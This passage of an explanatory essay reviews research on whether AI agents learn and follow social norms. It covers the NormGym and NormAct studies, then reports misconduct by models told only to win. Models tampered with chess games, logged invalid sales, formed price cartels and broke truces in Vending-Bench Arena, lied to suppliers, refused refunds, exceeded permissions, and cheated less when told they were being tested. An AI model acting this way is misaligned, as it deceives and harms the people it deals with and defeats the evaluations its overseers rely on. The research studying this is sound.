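So the average participant may have done worse than Claude Opus 5. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks, as intended, but not that they solve them better than the models do.

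Li and colleagues also trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent on each norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. Without penalties for collisions and violations, the simpler of their two designs reached every goal in the café but usually broke the norm. With the penalties, it reached 10.7 per cent of its goals, and its joint success was 8.0 per cent. It waited on more than half its steps, and in about a fifth of the test episodes it did nothing but wait.

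### Learning from other people's mistakes

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents' acceptable behaviour.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six squares of anyone with a different shirt colour. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves, and none got a red X. The model kept its belief until one of its own moves was punished.

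In NormGym every violation gets a red X, so a single unpunished move was enough to disprove the belief. The model's memory covers only the last ten steps, but with 173 moves in 56 steps, or about three per step, it usually contained about 30 counterexamples.

An agent also has difficulty correcting a false prohibition through its own experience. If it believes it must keep its distance, it will tend to do so and will seldom find out that coming closer is harmless. The easiest way for it to discover the mistake is to watch others.

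However, Li and colleagues' test setup may explain part of the difference between the models' own violations and other agents'. The prompt reports the model's own punishments in text, while another agent's punishment appears only as a red X in the picture. The memory keeps up to five of the model's own earlier violations but none of other agents'. Once another agent's red X disappears, the only record of it is whatever the model wrote in its reasoning at the time. A fairer comparison would record both kinds of violation in the same way.

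The response to each acceptable move is also weak partly because such moves are far more common than violations. If 100 acceptable moves together taught a model as much as one violation, each would appear to have a hundredth of the effect. This doesn't explain the episode with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which 173 acceptable moves together had no visible effect.

People seem to use this evidence more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people tend to identify and adopt the norms of their local communities from an early age. Most participants in Li and colleagues' study said they had relied on watching others, either alone or together with their own violations. But these answers are self-reports, and the researchers didn't track participants' beliefs step by step.

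The models' difficulty may have little to do with norms in particular. *Witness* (2026) tests models on puzzles with hidden rules and no other agents, and the best of 18 leading models solved only 24 per cent of the private test levels. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies confirmation bias in models that must discover a rule by proposing examples. A model with this bias mostly proposes examples that fit its current guess, so it seldom finds out when that guess is wrong.

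The models' final beliefs also contained many invented rules. When Li and colleagues split Claude Opus 5's beliefs into separate rules, 43 per cent were neither part of the norm nor implied by it, and another 29 per cent only repeated the instructions. Following an unnecessary prohibition usually takes an agent a few extra steps and loses it 0.1 points per step, while missing a real prohibition loses it 20 points. Caution is therefore sensible in NormGym, but in a real café a newcomer who followed a dozen imaginary rules would seem odd.

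GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the rules and judged the accuracy of all the beliefs, including its own. Thirty people checked a sample of its accuracy ratings and agreed with about 70 per cent of them, but they saw the model's rating and explanation first, which may have influenced them.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, whose agents learned rules by watching others obey them, suggest using a language model to identify plausible norms before their method evaluates the evidence. In the shirt-colour example, such a system would have rejected the false rule almost immediately.

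### Copying a group's habits

A newcomer who copies everything the group does can follow a norm without identifying it. To test for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time. They gave all the scripted agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after every move or using the same exit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms. It did worse on the other two, each of which banned a particular door. In one of these two cases, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way.

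This is some evidence against mere copying, but the test was fairly easy to pass because Li and colleagues chose norms that the model had already mastered. Copying a harmless habit, such as pausing, also doesn't count as a violation, so a model could imitate every pause and still get a perfect score.

*Reading the Room*, which shares two authors with the NormGym paper, reports contrasting results. In its experiments, a small language model joins two others that are debating difficult exam questions. The other two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as including a smiley face or replacing "and" with an invented word. Otherwise they reply "No response." Newcomers that could look back only at the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they used a leading model. The researchers therefore added a second model to infer the norm and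 edit the newcomer's messages.

The researchers then gave individual members of the group quirks that nobody enforced. The editing models copied these along with the norm, and the ones that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. They kept copying even when the quirks got in the way of the task. When messages were limited to 200 words and the quirks used up space, such as opening with a sonnet, the strongest editing model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

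The researchers asked for some of the copying in *Reading the Room*. One editing method was given only messages from established members and had to make the newcomer's message consistent with them, so it couldn't tell a quirk from a norm. Methods that took sanctions into account copied somewhat less. The sanction, "No response", was also much less informative than a red X because it didn't identify which part of a message was wrong. These differences, and the use of weaker models, may explain why copying was a bigger problem in *Reading the Room* than in NormGym.

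### Training on some norms and testing on others

Li and colleagues tried to teach normative competence to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, using a separate copy for each family. They compared four exercises: picking the norm from a list, choosing a permitted action, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and a mixture of the last two.

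The untrained model never achieved joint success on the 17 held-out norms. Training on the mixture worked best, with joint success in 13.7 per cent of test episodes. Training the model to pick the norm from a list led to 3.9 per cent, training it to choose actions led to 2.0 per cent, and training it to judge others' moves led to zero. Each norm had only three test episodes, or 51 in total, so the best result was seven successes.

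The model did learn the exercises. After training on the mixture, it judged 83.6 per cent of moves correctly on held-out norms, up from 53.4 per cent. But that exercise gave it a ready-made history and a single move to judge, whereas in the full test it had to form its own belief over 200 steps and act on it. In that test, its beliefs still hardly changed in response to what other agents did.

The comparison between exercises isn't entirely fair. The copies that practised choosing actions or picking norms first learned from successful games by other models, while the copy that only judged moves skipped this step, which may explain its poor result. We can also infer little from a model this small about what the same training would do for Claude Opus 5.

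The training in *Failing to Falsify* instead taught models ways to counter confirmation bias when they test their guesses, and the benefit carried over to another kind of rule-discovery task. Such training might suit NormGym better than more practice with particular norms, since the model with the false belief about shirt colours mainly needed to look for counterexamples.

### Norms that models already know

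Language models have already encountered most real norms. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests them on familiar ones, such as waiting in a queue and returning a borrowed mop. A model sees a simulated scene from a first-person view, receives an ordinary goal and plans a series of actions. The instructions don't mention the norm, and the model can reach the goal with or without following it.

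Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 scenes. Without a reminder, the models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. The researchers then repeated the scenes with a broad reminder, such as to follow social order, and with the rule itself. These are the percentages of trials in which the models followed the norm:

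| | No reminder | Broad reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven tasks | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 |
| Giving way | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| Returning shared objects | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 |

The models had almost certainly learned that people shouldn't jump queues. They still jumped the queue in most trials, even when the instructions prohibited it, so some of the failures must come from poor planning or from misreading the scene.

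Zhao and colleagues tried two other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro. Giving it general norms from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6 to 24.5 per cent. Describing the relevant facts, for example that several people were standing in a line, raised it to 67.1 per cent. This suggests that the model had learned the norms but often failed to recognise when one applied. Some descriptions hinted at the norm more strongly than others; the one for private bedrooms included an instruction to consider whether to enter.

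NormGym makes it much easier to notice that there is a norm to learn, because its prompt says that a social norm may apply, explains the red X and tells the model to work out the norm. In an unfamiliar office, a model would first have to suspect that there was something to learn. NormAct tests whether a model notices when a familiar norm applies, while NormGym tests whether it can learn an unfamiliar one. An agent joining a Go club would need both abilities. It may have read that players resign lost games, but it would have to remember this during a game and find out what that club considers a lost game.

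### From queue shapes to lost games

Li and colleagues acknowledge that real communities are less tidy than NormGym, where the norm never changes, sanctions are immediate and public, and the other agents follow scripts. Because the red X appears on the same step as the offence, an agent can fairly easily tell what caused it. A Go player who gets a curt goodbye after a long game may have offended by playing on, by moving slowly or by not saying thank you. NormGym's scripted agents also can't answer questions, while a person unsure about a queue can ask where it ends. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell include seeking out such information among the abilities a competent agent needs.

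The arbitrary norms ensure that a good score comes from inference instead of memory, but they also prevent a model from using a norm's purpose to work it out, as people can. Someone who understands why players resign can work out when an opponent would prefer to continue, whereas the shape of a NormGym queue serves no purpose. A model that does badly in NormGym might therefore still handle resignation well, by combining what it has read with an understanding of why people resign.

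The point at which a game counts as lost is largely a convention, which makes it more like NormGym's norms. A newcomer would learn it mainly by watching other members resign, usually without seeing anyone punished. The models in NormGym learned least from this kind of evidence.

Restraint towards a weaker opponent is further from anything in NormGym. The closest norms are those that treat agents differently according to shirt colour, and Claude Opus 5 did worst on the family that contains them. But shirt colour is visible and a NormGym norm is either violated or not, while a player who is far ahead has to judge matters of degree that nobody can see, such as the opponent's skill.

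NormGym also deducts 20 points for each violation, which gives the newcomer a reason to follow any norm it discovers. A Go program rewarded only for winning has no such reason, so it could learn exactly when the club's members resign and still play every game to the end.

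## Language-model agents told only to win

Unlike a Go program, a language model is trained on a great deal of human writing about fair play, so an agent built on one might behave decently even when its instructions mention only winning or profit. Researchers have tested this by giving agents such instructions and a chance to succeed in a way most people would condemn.

### A lost game and a missed quota

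In 2025, Palisade Research had language models play chess against Stockfish, a much stronger chess program. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts that several reasoning models tampered with the game in a substantial share of trials instead of losing. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Two models without this training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried something similar only after a hint that normal play would fail.

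A person in that position would usually resign. Tournaments between language models could show whether models do the same, but only if the software allows resignation. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models play more than 800 games. Its listed endings include checkmate, stalemate, forfeits and a limit on moves, but not resignation, and a model has to produce a move on every turn. A model that tried to resign would presumably forfeit for failing to make a legal move, so the results can't show whether models would resign if they could.

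Chess is also only one setting. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing something its users did not intend. In the task most like a lost game, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter. The genuine sales fall short of its quota, so an honest agent has to miss the target. But the model's emails give it the chance to log invalid sales, such as one that belongs to someone else.

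Every model tested exploited most of the eight tasks at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. To see whether reasoning training was responsible, the researchers compared four open models before and after such training. The rate of exploitation rose by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms, so a rate of 10 per cent would become 13 to 27 per cent. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, since before the training some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them.

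### Shopkeepers in competition

An agent running a business can misbehave in more ways than one playing chess. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each has its own score.

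Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed in July 2026. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose customers buy 300 bottles and always choose the cheapest machine, splitting evenly if prices are equal. At the agreed price, each shop sells 100 bottles and makes $65. But by charging a cent less than the others, Sol can sell all 300 and make $192. If all three cut prices, each earns less than under the agreement, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

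According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts don't show which model was least reliable, because a model that makes many agreements has more to break. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, adds that Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 without telling it for a week, while both rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also set up as a wholesaler without being asked, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

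It is also unclear whether keeping or breaking a price truce counts as good conduct, because keeping the promise to competitors makes customers pay more. An agent can avoid both betraying competitors and harming customers only by refusing to make the agreement.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it every time, whereas Opus 5 had suggested or entered a price-fixing deal in each of its six Arena games. But Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The rival supplier matched the false price.

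Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Critics of the Diplomacy program Cicero could not apply a test this strict because they could not read its plans.

The table sets conduct beside the average balance after a year of running a machine alone. The cartels come from the Arena games.

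| Model | Balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined price cartels, invented rival quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Did not collude, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

The most honest model earned the most, so an agent doesn't need to lie to do well here. Within the Claude family, better-behaved models have sometimes earned less. Opus 5.5 made about $1,950 less than Opus 5, but that gap is smaller than the published margin of error for Opus 5 alone, which is about $2,100. The models also differ in general ability, so it is hard to tell how much any of them gained by misbehaving.

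### Free-riding

Some bad conduct involves no deceit. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among the players. Suppose four players have 20 points each and the pot grows by 60 per cent. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 points. If one player keeps their 20 points while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24.

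*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models often free-ride in such games, while some conventional language models keep cooperation high. In this example, each point a player contributes returns only 0.4 points to that player, so a model that reasons carefully about its own score will conclude that it should contribute nothing, at least if the others can't respond later.

### Ignorance, doubt or training

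A model may behave badly because it doesn't know the norm, because it thinks the norm doesn't apply, or because it learned in training to put the score first.

Ignorance explains little of what happened in the Arena. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later proposed setting price floors or dividing up products anyway. A model that invents a supplier's quote to bargain with also knows that the quote is false. The reason for Opus 5's low refunds is less clear. It refunded customers $8.54 across six Arena games, about $1.42 a game, but it might have overlooked some complaints, as language models often fail to notice that a familiar norm applies.

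The models may have doubted whether ordinary norms applied. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the competitors in July knew they were in a simulation. Their instructions also said that only money would count, which a model could reasonably read as permission to ignore everything else. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Opus 5 may have behaved worse in the Arena because it thought it was playing a game, but Anthropic's tests may also have missed something.

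The comparison of models before and after reasoning training is the best evidence for the third explanation. After the training, exploitation rose by an average of 301 per cent in the coding tasks and 43 per cent in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that these models did much of their training on coding problems, so they may have learned to exploit coding tests then. But more reasoning doesn't always make conduct worse. When the researchers let models reason for longer in the sales task, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales, while OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more.

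These explanations can overlap. A model trained on thousands of tasks where only the score mattered may learn to assume that only the score matters in a new task.

### Is it only a simulation?

Someone could object that hard play inside a simulation breaks no norm. Vending-Bench has no real customers to overcharge or suppliers to deceive. Its designers programmed some suppliers to use bait-and-switch tactics, so bluffing in return seems fair. Nobody calls people dishonest for lying in poker or betraying allies in Diplomacy, and the same could apply to a model that has inferred it is in a business game.

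This is a reasonable defence of undercutting a rival, and perhaps of lying to a simulated supplier. It doesn't cover the chess games, because a player who tampers with the game is no longer playing chess, and opponents would object to that even in a friendly game.

The defence also assumes that a model can tell a simulation from a real business. Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied in July that people can separate a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models reliably can. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details of the paper about it. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and a customer's complaint for a test question, and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It was largely right, but an agent that accepted the defence and had the same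 suspicions in a real shop would see nothing wrong with lying to real people.

Suspicion doesn't necessarily make a model ruthless. Fable 5.2 traded timidly, placing orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), by a contributor to the forum LessWrong, describes a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent.

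Telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a test made it more honest, which suggests that it had not cheated because it thought nothing in a test was real. But the added sentence both identified the task as a test and warned that someone was measuring conduct. A better experiment would tell some copies that they were in a simulation where nobody would check their conduct. The result also comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

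### Stating the norm and allowing defeat

The easiest remedy is to write the norm into the instructions. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each task, the overall rate of exploitation fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales task, so the models could evidently follow the norm but hadn't done so unasked. It fell less in the coding tasks, as we would expect if training had made exploitation a habit there.

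This remedy requires someone to know in advance what the agent might do wrong. An Arena agent told not to fix prices could still hide a duplicate shipment. The researchers had designed the tasks and could name each exploit, so they expect the remedy to work less well in real use.

They also tried giving models a way to give up. In one task, the model had to complete several assignments, but the file describing one of them was empty. Some models invented an answer. When told to skip any impossible assignment, Grok 4 invented answers in 7 per cent of attempts, and every other model did so in less than 3 per cent. Across the three impossible tasks, the option to give up greatly reduced exploitation by OpenAI's models and Grok 4, but exploitation by the other models stayed the same or rose slightly.

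The option may be less necessary for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

### Rewarding moral choices

Another approach is to change the model's goals through training. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model, Gemma 2, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. They asked the model which action would achieve the highest possible score, without mentioning morality in the prompt.

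The researchers compared four rewards. The first was the model's own points, and the second was both players' combined points. The third ignored points and deducted 3 whenever the model defected against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round. The fourth combined this penalty with the model's own points.

In any single round, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The penalty applies only to defecting after a partner has cooperated, and it turns this gain into a loss of 2. Defecting after a partner has defected still gains 1. The combined reward therefore favours copying the partner's last move. This is close to the behaviour of Cristina Bicchieri's norm follower, who cooperates on condition that others do.

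During training, the model played against a program that always copied its last move. When rewarded for its own points, the model learned to defect, even though constant defection against this opponent earns 1 point a round after the first and constant cooperation earns 3. When trained with the penalty alone, it almost never defected against a cooperator. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, which the penalty didn't require. Models that had first learned to be selfish partly unlearned it when the researchers switched to a moral reward.

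Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games with different payoffs and new names for the two actions. The model trained on the penalty still almost never defected against a cooperator. The model trained on combined points did less well, because it cooperated regardless of the game, even in one where cooperating reduced the combined points. It had learned to cooperate, which worked in its training game, rather than to maximize the combined points.

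Even the successful transfer was limited, because all five games used the same simple format of two actions and a table of points. When the researchers kept the original action names but swapped their meanings, the model's behaviour changed, so what it had learned was partly tied to particular words. A vending agent's choices aren't labelled as cooperation or defection, so someone would have to decide which of its emails to penalise.

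### Written principles

Developers also write down how their models should behave in general. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, because "it's also prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema, 2026).

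Fable 5.2's drop from 34 to 7 per cent is a clear departure from that principle. The Arena results are uneven too. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier Claude models, and found no deception. A few weeks later, in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 was the only one of three competitors to start price collusion, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. Opus 5 then joined cartels in every game, while Opus 5.5 did not join any. All four Arena models came out after the constitution, so written principles alone did not determine how a model would trade.

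In 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness improved or worsened the models' conduct, or by how much. Measuring the constitution's effect would take a different experiment, in which two copies of one model, one trained with the constitution and one without, ran the same shop.
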